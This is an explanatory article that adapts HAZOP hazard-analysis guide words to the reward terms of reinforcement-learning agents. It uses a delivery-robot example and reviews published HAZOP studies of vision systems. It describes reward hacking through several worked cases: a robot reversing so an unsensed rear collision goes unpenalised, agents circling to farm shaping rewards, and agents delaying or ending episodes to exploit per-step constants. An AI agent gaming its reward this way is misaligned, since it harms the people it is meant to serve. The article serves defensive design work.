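# Applying HAZOP guide words to reward terms in reinforcement learning

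## How a HAZOP works and what a reward function is

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review of a design. The team takes the design one part at a time, uses a short list of guide words such as "more", "none" and "reverse" to identify possible departures from the intended behaviour, and works out the causes and consequences of each. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1960s for pipes, pumps and reactors. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the program to collect more reward. A designer usually writes the reward as a formula with several terms, and a fault in one term can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Like a length of pipe, a reward term has an intended function, and the quantities in it can be too high, too low, missing or reversed, so a team can apply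 the same guide words to it.

### Origins in the chemical industry

Process plants grew quickly in the early 1960s, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, had trouble starting them up. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) describes one plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of its first start-up. The company concluded that the quality of its design reviews depended too heavily on who sat on the team, according to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page. ICI asked its method-study experts, who broke work into steps and questioned each one, for a formal procedure that engineers could run themselves.

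The first study, which Crawley dates to 1964, was of a phenol plant's design. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* lecture slides, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, put the beginnings at 1963. The ICI team started with critical examination, in which reviewers look for alternatives to each design choice. The team later looked instead for deviations, or ways a part might depart from what its designer intended. Crawley places the first trial of the fully developed method in 1968, on a boiler plant.

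Lawley, one of the ICI engineers who developed the method, published a paper on it in 1974. *HAZOP*, an entry in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, lists that paper as the first. In the same year, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and the consultant Lihou, in *Hazard & Operability Studies*, dates the method's wider use from that disaster. The petroleum industry adopted it, followed by the food and water industries, which were more concerned about contamination than explosions. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for the method, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016.

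### The team and the steps

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a typical team of five to eight people. The chair knows the method and is independent of the plant's operator. The team also includes the people who designed the process, its instruments and its electrical systems, and the manager who will run the plant. The team's job is to find problems, and under the guidelines, it puts off any problem it cannot solve quickly. Because the work is tedious, the guidelines limit sessions to half a day if possible, and Haugen and Rausand limit them to two hours.

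The team first divides the design into nodes, each small enough for someone to state its design intent, meaning what the designer wants it to do. The IEC standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) calls a node a "part", and its examples extend well beyond pipework to a step in a procedure, a clause in a contract, and an individual signal in a control system. A term in a reward formula can reasonably be treated as a part too.

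For each node, the team picks a parameter (a property such as flow, pressure or temperature) and combines it with a guide word to describe a deviation. For example, "more" with "temperature" means a temperature higher than intended. The seven basic guide words are listed below, with the meanings Haugen and Rausand give them and examples from a cooling water line.

| Guide word | Meaning in a process plant | On a cooling-water line |
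|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing of the design intent happens | No water flows |
| More | A quantity is higher than intended | A control valve fails open and too much water flows |
| Less | A quantity is lower than intended | A partly blocked pipe passes too little water |
| Reverse | The opposite of the design intent happens | Back-pressure drives water towards the supply |
| As well as | Something additional happens | Water flows, and contamination flows with it |
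| Part of | Only some of the design intent happens | Water reaches one of the two vessels it should cool |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | An open bypass sends the water elsewhere |

Most of the faults in the right-hand column appear in a list of typical causes from Hydro Tasmania (2026), an Australian power company, but the example for "part of" is invented. Two pairs of guide words are easy to confuse. The guide word is "less" when both vessels get half the proper flow, and "part of" when one gets full flow and the other gets none. Contamination is "as well as" because the water still cools the vessel, whereas water leaving through a bypass is "other than" because it does not.

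Some pairings of guide word and parameter make no sense. Lihou points out that "no temperature" would mean absolute zero. Crawley complains that teams fell into the habit of trying every guide word on every parameter, and recommends that they agree on a table of realistic combinations beforehand.

The team then fills in a worksheet for each remaining deviation, starting with its causes. Lihou distinguishes causes from deviations. When circulation stops in a cooling circuit, the loss of circulation is the deviation and a failed pump is one possible cause. A deviation usually has more than one possible cause. In ASEMS Online's example of a fuel line between two ships, "no flow" has three (a closed valve before the pump, a closed valve after it, and a blocked line or filter), each with its own consequences and safeguards.

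The team next works out the consequences as if the existing protection were absent. Lihou's reason is that the team may otherwise overlook a serious hazard. For example, if a valve can close by accident and an alarm in the control room would signal it, a team that counts on the alarm may write "minimal consequences" and move on, without discovering that the closed valve leads to a leak and possibly a fire unless someone reopens it within three minutes. After writing down the consequence, the team lists the safeguards, judges whether they are enough, and assigns an action to a named person if they are not. Lihou prefers actions that remove the cause to actions that reduce the consequence.

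Sources disagree about how much to write down. The New South Wales Department of Planning considers it enough in most cases to record the problems and all safeguards, so that nobody later removes a safeguard through ignorance. Lihou wants every combination recorded, including those that led nowhere, because a deviation that was harmless in the original design may cause harm after a modification. Lihou's advice seems better for reward functions, since engineers retune them so often.

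### One worksheet row: no cooling water

On December 19, 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a maker of a fuel additive in Jacksonville, Florida. The explosion killed four people and injured 32, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). A teaching module from the University of Michigan (2021) describes the sequence of events. When the reactor reached 360°F, the operator could not start the flow of cooling water to the jacket around it. The temperature kept rising, and the reaction produced hydrogen faster than the valve on a one-inch vent could release it. Then the solvent began to react in the presence of sodium, releasing more heat. EHS Today's *CSB*, a trade-press report on the investigation, puts the threshold for that solvent reaction at 390°F, only slightly above the normal production temperature. A blocked supply pipe or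 a failed valve probably caused the cooling failure. The reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of trouble.

A HAZOP team studying the cooling-water line as its node would write down the design intent (deliver enough water to hold the batch at production temperature), choose the parameter "flow" and apply the guide word "none". The resulting row might read as follows, with illustrative actions.

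| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Supply pipe blocks; valve fails shut | Temperature and pressure rise; above 390°F the solvent reacts and the reactor bursts within minutes | Pressure-control valve on the hydrogen vent, which cannot keep up with a runaway reaction | Add an independent water supply; add a low-flow alarm; test the mixture above production temperature and size the vent to the result |

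The third column is the hardest to fill in. Any team would reach the deviation "no flow" in its first hour, but the guide word only raises the question of what could follow. To answer it, the team has to know about the solvent reaction or find out about it, and the investigators concluded that T2 had not recognised the hazard despite several near-misses.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives an observation at each time step, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, and chooses an action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. The action changes the surroundings, and a reward function returns a number $r_t$ for that step. The designer writes the reward function or fits it to data. An episode is one run from start to finish.

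Training does not try to maximise the reward at any single step. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it counts for about 0.003%, so a penalty that arrives 100 steps after the action that caused it has practically no influence on what the agent learns. With $\gamma = 1$, there is no discounting.

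Most hand-written reward functions are weighted sums. Take a small delivery robot that should reach a goal without wasting its battery or hitting anyone:

$$r_t = w_p\,p_t - w_e\,e_t - w_c\,c_t$$

Here $p_t$ is progress, measured as how many metres closer to the goal the robot moved in that step; $e_t$ is the energy it used, in joules; and $c_t$ is 1 if it hit someone and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_p$, $w_e$ and $w_c$ set how much a metre, a joule and a collision count relative to one another. The energy and collision terms are penalties, since they lower the reward.

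Some invented numbers show how the terms trade off. Let the weights be 1 per metre, 0.01 per joule and 100 per collision, let the goal be 20 metres away, and ignore discounting. The robot can go through a crowded doorway, which uses 400 joules and leads to a collision on one trip in ten, or take a detour, which uses 900 joules and causes no collisions. The doorway has an average return of 20 − 4 − 10 = 6, and the detour has a return of 20 − 9 = 11. Standing still has a return of 0. If training works, the robot will learn to take the detour, which is what the designer wanted.

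### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the formula used in training, and the true reward measures what the designer wanted. The two can easily differ. Suppose the robot can drive backwards but has a collision sensor only on its front bumper. If it reverses through the doorway, it still hits someone on one trip in ten, but $c_t$ stays at 0. The proxy return is now 20 − 4 = 16, the highest of all the options, while the true return is still 6. If the robot discovers this behaviour during training, it will learn to keep doing it because of the higher proxy return.

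Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. A robot that wanders about and never arrives is not reward hacking, because its training failed and it does badly on both. The reversing robot is reward hacking, since training successfully raised its proxy reward, which was the wrong quantity. The true reward seldom exists as a formula (if it did, the designer would probably train on it), so people estimate it by watching the agent, running separate tests, or reviewing complaints after release.

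### Why a reward term does not respond like a pipe

At T2, chemistry determined what happened when there was "no flow". The solvent's reaction above 390°F did not depend on anyone's intentions, and a second reactor in the same state would have behaved in much the same way. The team's difficulty was that they did not know about the reaction, but they could have learned about it from a laboratory test.

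Altering a reward term has no fixed effect of that kind. The reward affects behaviour only through training, so the result depends on which policy now has the highest return, which varies with all the other terms and the agent's other options. In the robot example, lowering the collision weight from 100 to 60 raises the doorway's return to 10, but the detour's is still higher at 11, so the best policy does not change. Lowering the weight to 40 raises the doorway's return to 12, so the best policy is now to use the doorway, where the robot hits someone on one trip in ten.

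With the collision weight back at 100, raising the energy weight from 0.01 to 0.022 lowers the detour's return to 0.2 and the doorway's to 1.2. The best policy is then to drive into the crowd, even though the collision term has its original weight. At an energy weight of 0.03, both routes have negative returns, so the robot does best by not moving.

These results took a few lines of arithmetic because the example allowed only three behaviours. A real agent has far more, including some, like reversing, that its designer never thought to list. Whether the agent finds them during training depends on the algorithm, how the agent explores and partly on chance, so two runs with the same faulty reward can end in different behaviour. A team that fills in the consequence column for a reward term is therefore predicting the result of a search, and it may have to train the agent to check the prediction.

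## What each guide word means for a reward term

Flow and pressure are obvious parameters for a pipe, but a reward term is a piece of arithmetic, so a team has to choose its own. The IEC standard suggests describing a part by its input, the activity it performs on that input, and its output, and it counts data as an input like any other material. A weighted sum splits easily along those lines:

$$r_t = \sum_i g_i\,w_i\,f_i(x_i)$$

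The input $x_i$ is what the program measures for term $i$. The function $f_i$ turns the measurement into a score, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much the score counts. The condition $g_i$ is 1 on the steps where the term applies and 0 on the others. Designers often leave $g_i$ out of the formula because they intend the term to apply on every step, which makes the condition easy to overlook.

For example, in the delivery robot's collision term, $x$ could be the force on the bumper in newtons (N), and $f$ could be 1 if the force exceeds 5 N and 0 otherwise. The weight is −100, since penalty terms have negative weights in this notation. The condition limits the penalty to the first step of each contact, so one collision lowers the return by 100 however long the contact lasts. The design intent is to lower the return by 100 each time the robot hits a person.

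### Earlier adaptations

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied the full set of guide words to the terms of a reward function, so the definitions and guide-word tables below are original analysis, not an established procedure.

Engineers have adapted the guide words to related subjects. Molloy (2022) chose a set for the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies them to systems with machine-learning components. In a presentation for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, Chambers (2025) argued that traditional HAZOP misses risks specific to AI, such as dependence on training data, and proposed an adapted version for industry.

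Two papers connect hazard analysis with rewards, but both start from a hazard and use it to change the reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) turns a HAZOP finding into a cost term for a delivery vehicle. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) looks for unsafe actions in a trained drone policy and feeds the findings back into training, for instance as a penalty for touching down too fast.

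*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) is the most useful model for the definitions. Guiochet drew diagrams of what a robot and its user do, listed the attributes of each element, and made a table of what every guide word means for every attribute. With the table, an analyst does not have to work out the meaning of a guide word each time. For a condition, "none" means that the program does not evaluate it, so it could have any value. For example, one of his robots helps elderly patients stand up, on condition that its battery has enough charge. If "none" applies to that condition, the robot does not check its charge, so it may start to lift a patient when its battery is low and stop halfway, and the patient may fall.

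### The guide words as operations

Analysts can do the same for a reward term. The IEC lists "early" and "late" as supplementary guide words for timing, in addition to the basic seven. They matter for rewards because a reward often arrives some time after the action that earned it.

| Guide word | Change to the term $g\,w\,f(x)$ |
|---|---|
| None | $x$ carries no signal, or $f$, $w$ or $g$ stays at 0 |
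| More | A quantity is too large: $w$ becomes $kw$ with $k > 1$, $f$ has too wide a range, or $g$ is 1 on too many steps |
| Less | A quantity is too small: $k$ lies between 0 and 1, a limit clips $f$, or $g$ is 1 on too few steps |
| Reverse | $w$ becomes $-w$, $f$ falls where it should rise, or $g$ is 1 exactly when it should be 0 |
| As well as | The term rewards something extra: $f(x) + h(z)$ in place of $f(x)$ |
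| Part of | The term works properly for some cases and is 0 for the rest |
| Other than | A different quantity $z$ takes the place of $x$, or a different function the place of $f$ |
| Early | The term responds before the event it should respond to |
| Late | The term responds $k$ steps after the event, so discounting shrinks it by a further factor $\gamma^k$ |

"Less" and "part of" are as easy to confuse here as they are with cooling water. The guide word is "less" if the program checks the bumper only on every tenth step, because it then misses some collisions of every kind. The guide word is "part of" if the program checks the front bumper but has no sensor at the back, because it then misses one recognisable kind of collision completely. The second fault is usually worse in reinforcement learning, because an agent can learn to drive backwards but can't easily time its collisions to fall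 between checks.

The next table applies each word to the four parameters of the collision term.

| Guide word | Input (bumper force) | Function (1 above 5 N) | Weight (−100) | Condition (first step of a contact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sensor cable comes loose and the force reads 0 | Threshold exceeds the sensor's maximum, so $f$ is always 0 | Weight is still 0 after a test | The flag for a new contact never turns on |
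| More | Sensor reads high, so bumps in the floor look like collisions | A 0.5 N threshold counts brushing against a coat | −1,000: a slight risk of collision rules out a route | The charge repeats on every step of a contact |
| Less | Sensor reads low and misses light collisions | A 50 N threshold misses most collisions | −40: the crowded doorway becomes the best route | The program checks only every tenth step |
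| Reverse | The reading falls as the force rises | $f$ is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it | +100: collisions raise the return | The first step is free and later steps cost 100 each |
| As well as | The bumper also registers walls | $f$ also counts sudden stops as collisions | The same constant sets the energy weight | The charge also applies when someone walks into the parked robot |
| Part of | Only the front bumper has a sensor | $f$ ignores sideways force | One of three training maps has no collision weight | The term applies only while the robot carries a parcel |
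| Other than | The program reads a wheel sensor | $f$ measures the change in force, so a steady push costs almost nothing | The collision and energy weights change places | The charge follows a customer complaint |
| Early | A camera predicts a contact that may not happen | – | The full weight applies from the first episode, and the robot learns to stand still before it learns the route | The charge applies when a person comes within a metre |
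| Late | The reading lags by two seconds | $f$ averages the force over ten seconds | The weight reaches −100 only near the end of training | The charge arrives at the end of the episode |

One cell is empty because a function can hardly respond before its input changes. Some of the other cells have overlapping effects. For example, when "late" is applied to the condition, a delay of 100 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ is roughly like cutting the weight from 100 to 37. The doorway becomes the robot's best route once the weight drops below 50, so the delay alone could send the robot into the crowd.

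Researchers who study reward errors have their own names for some entries in this table. A misweighting error is "more" or "less" applied to a weight, an ontological error is close to "other than" applied to an input or function, and a scope error is "part of".

### Faults and gaps

Each cell can describe an implementation fault, where the code doesn't do what the formula says, or a gap, where the code is correct but the formula doesn't do what the designer wanted. The IEC's definition of design intent covers both, since it refers to the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour", and a fault departs from the specified behaviour while a gap departs from the desired behaviour.

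Applying "part of" to the bumper can reveal a fault or a gap. It is a fault if the designer specified sensors all round and the rear one has failed, and a gap if the designer specified only a front sensor because the robot was supposed to drive forwards. The robot reverses through the doorway in both cases, but they need different checks. An engineer can find the fault by pushing on the rear bumper and comparing the program's output with the formula. The same test would not reveal the gap, because the formula itself gives 0 for a collision at the back. To find the gap, somebody has to notice that the robot can reverse, by thinking about it or by watching it happen.

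A team should therefore ask in each cell whether the program could do this by mistake and whether the correct formula already does it in some situation. The second question is easy to skip because "only part of the collisions count" sounds like a hypothetical breakdown. It is also more urgent, because a gap in the formula is present from the first training step, while a fault may never occur.

Gaps are especially common under "as well as", because designers deliberately add extra rewards to speed up learning. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that should score goals. Goals are rare at first, so the designer adds a small reward for getting the ball. Both terms then work as specified, but the robot can earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

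### Filling in the consequence column

To find out which policy has the highest return under the altered reward, the team can list a few candidate behaviours, calculate their returns, and compare the ranking with the original one. The list should include the intended behaviour and some degenerate ones: doing nothing, ending the episode as soon as possible, prolonging it to the limit, and repeating whatever gives the most reward.

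The numbers below use the robot's original weights (1 per metre, 0.01 per joule, 100 per collision). For the "as well as" row, suppose the robot has to stop suddenly once on every trip through the doorway and once on one detour in five.

| Deviation in the collision term | Doorway | Detour | Standing still | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deviation | 6 | 11 | 0 | Detour |
| None: the weight is 0 | 16 | 11 | 0 | Doorway |
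| More: the weight is −1,000 | −84 | 11 | 0 | Detour |
| Reverse: the weight is +100 | 26 | 11 | 0 | Doorway |
| As well as: sudden stops also cost 100 | −94 | −9 | 0 | Standing still |

The "more" row is harmless here, but it would not be if the detour carried even a 2% risk of collision, because the detour's return would then be −9. In the "as well as" row, the designer probably added the penalty for sudden stops to make the robot drive more smoothly, but the robot never leaves as a result, which would be hard to guess from the deviation alone.

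The "reverse" row is wrong, or at least incomplete. If each collision adds 100, the agent maximises its reward by staying in the doorway and hitting people repeatedly, which is far worse than driving through once. None of the three listed behaviours is that bad. Before writing down a consequence, the team should look for the situation in which the altered term gives the most reward per step and check whether the agent can stay in it or return to it.

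### Deviations that cannot change the best policy

The team can use a theorem to dismiss some deviations without listing any behaviours. In the simplest case, multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With all three weights ten times as large, the robot's returns are 60, 110 and 0, and the detour is still best. The result does not cover changing only one of the three weights, because that changes the terms' relative weights.

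The other case concerns additions to the reward. Designers often add a reward for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of addition preserves the optimal policy. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state $s$ (the situation the agent is in), and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

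$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions don't change the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ does not affect how policies rank. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

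The cancellation depends on penalising the agent for moving away as well as rewarding it for moving closer. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. The bicycle was rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The guide word is "part of", since the term covered movement in only one direction. The delivery robot would do something similar if its progress term ignored negative progress. At 20 joules per metre, driving one metre forwards and one metre back would bring a reward of 1 and an energy penalty of 0.4. After 19 such trips the robot would have a return of 11.4, more than the 11 it gets for the detour, and it could continue until the episode ended.

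Multiplying a correct shaping term $F$ by any number $k$ gives another shaping term, with potential $k\Phi$. Applying "more", "less", "none" or even "reverse" to the term's weight therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, so the team can dismiss these four prompts when checking for changes to that policy. They may still ruin the training run. A reversed shaping term rewards the agent for moving away from the goal, and in practice the agent may never find it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the theorem describes the best policies and does not predict how learning will proceed.

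Ng, Harada and Russell showed that an addition without this form may change the best policy unless the designer can assume something about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that an addition is safe for every possible base reward exactly when all policies do equally well under the addition alone. If the base reward is 0 everywhere, all policies are optimal, and a safe addition has to keep them so. Conversely, if the addition gives every policy the same return, it cannot change their order under any base reward. To test an extra term, the team can therefore imagine training the agent on that term alone. If the agent would then prefer one behaviour to another, the team cannot use the theorem to dismiss the deviation and has to compare returns.

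### When episodes end

Most training is episodic, so the final state's potential does not vanish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping and a discount factor of $\gamma$, it receives $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second. It therefore chooses wrongly whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99 (about 0.1), as it is in almost every real system. The remedy is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state the episode stops, even if it stops only because time ran out.

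The delivery robot shows why a team should not apply this remedy automatically. Its progress term looks exactly like shaping, with $\gamma = 1$ and a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. Over an episode, the term adds up to 20 minus the final distance, and this sum is the robot's only reason to move. If an engineer sets the final potential to 0 in every episode, the term gives 20 to a robot that never moves, so standing still scores higher than the detour, 20 to 11. Whether the term should be able to change the best policy depends on its design intent, so the team has to write down that intent before applying the remedy.

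Adding a constant to the reward is an even simpler change that can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent gets +1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and the episode otherwise stops after 100 steps. A designer then adds 0.1 to the reward on every step. The constant would be harmless in a discounted task that never ends, because it would add the same total to every policy's return. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore treats a constant shift as a special case of potential shaping.

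With episodes, the agent can affect how many times it collects the constant. Ignoring discounting, the returns are as follows.

| Behaviour | Without the constant | With +0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal at step 10 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Never reach the goal | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the goal at step 100 | 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

The best policy is to wait beside the goal and step onto it at the last moment. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left may do better to stay away, because arriving before step 90 earns less than the 10 it would get by never arriving. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, never reaching the goal still has a higher return (about 6.3) than reaching it at step 10 (about 1.9). The constant can also be much smaller than 0.1, since without discounting, anything above 1/90 (about 0.011) per step makes avoiding the goal better than reaching it at step 10.

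A negative constant pushes the agent to end the episode sooner. Designers often subtract a little on each step to make an agent hurry. Suppose the agent gets −0.1 per step and +1 for reaching a goal 30 steps away, and a pit five steps away also ends the episode. The return is −3 + 1 = −2 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for falling into the pit. The agent will learn to jump into the pit unless the designer adds a penalty for it.

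These effects can't be seen from the reward term alone. The effect of "As well as: 0.1 on every step" depends entirely on the rules for ending an episode, even though it looks like the mildest deviation in the worksheet. Those rules and the discount factor don't belong to any single term, so a team should study them as a separate node.

### How many prompts

Seven guide words and four parameters give 28 prompts per term, or 36 with "early" and "late" added. The delivery robot's reward has three terms, so a full pass with the basic seven words takes 84 prompts, and a ten-term reward would take 280.

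Guiochet's records give some idea of how much of this effort is useful. In a project on a mobile robot arm for factories, an analyst considered 1,397 deviations in the messages between robot and user. Of these, 589 had a meaningful interpretation and 274 led to a recommendation. In a later project on a similar robot, only 87 of 2,196 deviations were meaningful and 36 led to recommendations. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time. The yield for a reward term might be better or worse than for robots and their users, but 280 prompts is far fewer than the number of deviations in either study.

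Many of the 28 also share a consequence. The term is a product, so doubling the weight has the same effect on the reward as doubling the function, and applying "none" to the function, the weight or the condition always makes the term 0. Guiochet also found that several guide words led to the same hazard, and did not consider this repetition a problem. The team can work out a shared consequence once and copy it to the other rows. The causes still need separate rows, because a weight left at 0 after a test and a flag that never turns on are different mistakes that an engineer would look for in different places.

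## Two published studies: a computer-vision checklist and an underwater vehicle

Two teams have published HAZOP studies of software that interprets camera images. The first, in 2015, drew up a checklist of situations that cause errors in computer vision and tested part of it on real images. The second, in 2022, studied an underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to recognise objects. Both teams had to divide a system into parts without pipes to guide them, decide whether the standard guide words were enough, and find time for all the combinations of guide words and parameters. A team that studies a reward function has the same problems.

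### Following information instead of fluid

Researchers usually test a vision program on a fixed set of images with known right answers, called the ground truth. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, starts from the common complaint that programs that score well on public test sets often do badly in the real world. No test set can include every image, since there are about $10^{739{,}811}$ possible greyscale images of just 640 by 480 pixels. The team therefore wanted a list of situations that commonly cause errors, so that anyone could check which of them a test set covers.

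The team considered two other methods of risk analysis. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with a system's components and lists the ways each can fail. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident, such as hitting the car in front, and works back to its causes. The team chose HAZOP because it works even when people know little about the system at the start, and because guide words give them ideas. The same reasons apply to reward functions, because a designer who could already name the accident at the top of a fault tree would probably have written a penalty for it.

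The team traced the flow of information to and through the vision program, as a conventional HAZOP traces the flow of fluid. In their model, the scene contains all the information the program needs. Light carries some of that information to the camera, and fog, reflections and shadows destroy part of it on the way. The camera loses more when it converts the light into digital data, and the program can lose still more, for example through rounding. A hazard is anything that causes information loss at any stage. Every loss eventually affects the program's output, but the team recorded each hazard where it first occurs.

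The model has seven nodes, which Zendel and colleagues call locations: light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. The first four are outside the camera and the software. Each location has its own parameters, and there are 52 in total. The medium's parameters, for example, are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

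The team kept the seven basic guide words and added ten more, five for space (such as "close/remote") and five for time (such as "before/after"). Applying 17 guide words to 52 parameters gave them 884 combinations. These are four of the resulting entries, slightly reworded.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | The program cannot match points reliably |
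| Light source, intensity | More | The light is brighter than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The program treats the reflection as a real scene |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand at regular intervals | The program confuses one object with another |

Most such entries are gaps rather than faults, in the sense used earlier for rewards. The code does what its author intended but still fails on an input such as a blank surface.

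At least three of the authors worked through the combinations for each location separately and then compared their results. One combination could have several meanings, so the 884 combinations led to 947 entries. The work took a year, including meetings.

Some combinations had no sensible meaning. "Close" and "remote" do not apply to a camera's electronics, and the guide words for time were a poor fit for the optics and the medium. However, the team reports that even these combinations led to interpretations that would have been hard to find otherwise. This is some evidence against Crawley's advice to agree on a table of realistic combinations first. Doing so saves time but removes the odd combinations before anyone has thought about them.

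### Testing the checklist on stereo cameras

Zendel and colleagues tested whether the entries describe real problems by applying the list to stereo vision, which estimates distance using two cameras side by side. For each point in the left image, a program searches for the same point in the right image. The shift between the two positions, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. On a blank wall, the matching point is hard to find because every patch looks the same.

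Six computer-vision experts, some of them new to the list, went through all 947 entries. They rejected 552 as irrelevant to stereo vision and could not judge another 106 from existing test data, leaving 289. They then looked for examples of these in three popular test sets, two from the Middlebury collection of indoor scenes and one, KITTI, of road scenes. The last column is the number of hazards found divided by 289.

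| Test set | Image pairs | Different hazards found | Share of relevant hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the best of the three covered only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. All three lacked many effects from multiple light sources, the medium or the sensor. A program could therefore do well on all of them without being tested on most of the situations on the list.

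The experts also outlined the area of the image that each hazard affected. The team ran six stereo-matching programs and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was missing or off by more than two pixels. They divided the error rate inside the outlined areas by the error rate for whole images, so a ratio of 1 would mean the hazards made no difference.

| Program | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
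|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census matching | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Semi-global block matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1 and average about 1.6, although the hazards made little difference to the last program on two of the test sets. As a control, the team moved boxes of the same size to random places in the same images. The error rate in those boxes was about the same as for whole images, so the higher rates did not come from measuring small areas.

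The KITTI ratios vary the most, which the team attributes to missing ground truth. KITTI's ground truth comes from a laser scanner, and reflective, transparent or very dark surfaces disrupt the scanner as well as the cameras. The scanner provided ground truth for 45.7% of the pixels in whole images but only 37.4% in the outlined areas. Comparing a proxy reward with the true reward can run into the same problem. If the delivery robot's engineers check its collision count against video from a forward-facing camera, they will miss the person it reverses into, whom the front bumper also failed to detect.

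The test shows that the listed hazards are real, at least for stereo vision. It does not show that the guide words were needed to find them, because no second group of experts marked difficult areas without the list, and such a group might well have picked the same blank walls and glare. It also does not show that the list is complete, which would require checking whether any entry explains the errors outside the outlined areas. Zendel and colleagues do not consider the list final and planned to add to it.

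A team can roughly estimate how complete a study is by having two people do it separately. Suppose one finds 30 hazards, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's hazards, so if every hazard was equally easy to find, the 20 they found are about half of the total. That puts the total at about 40 (30 × 20 / 15), of which the two lists together contain 35. The true total is probably higher, because experts often overlook the same hazards. The vision team's method would have allowed this calculation, but the team did not publish how much the separate lists overlapped.

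None of the six programs learned its matching rules from data, so the test gives no evidence about learned vision systems, let alone about an agent whose training responds to its own errors.

### An underwater vehicle at three levels

A learned system can fail because of something that happened long before it was switched on, such as a mistake in its training data. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, addresses this with a method called HILLS, which carries out a separate HAZOP at each of three levels. The example is a vehicle that has to find an underwater dock and park in it. Its cameras send images to YOLO, a neural network that recognises and locates objects, and a path planner uses the result.

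| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction; object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. At the third level, a network of up to five layers has one node per layer, and a larger network has one node per block of layers.

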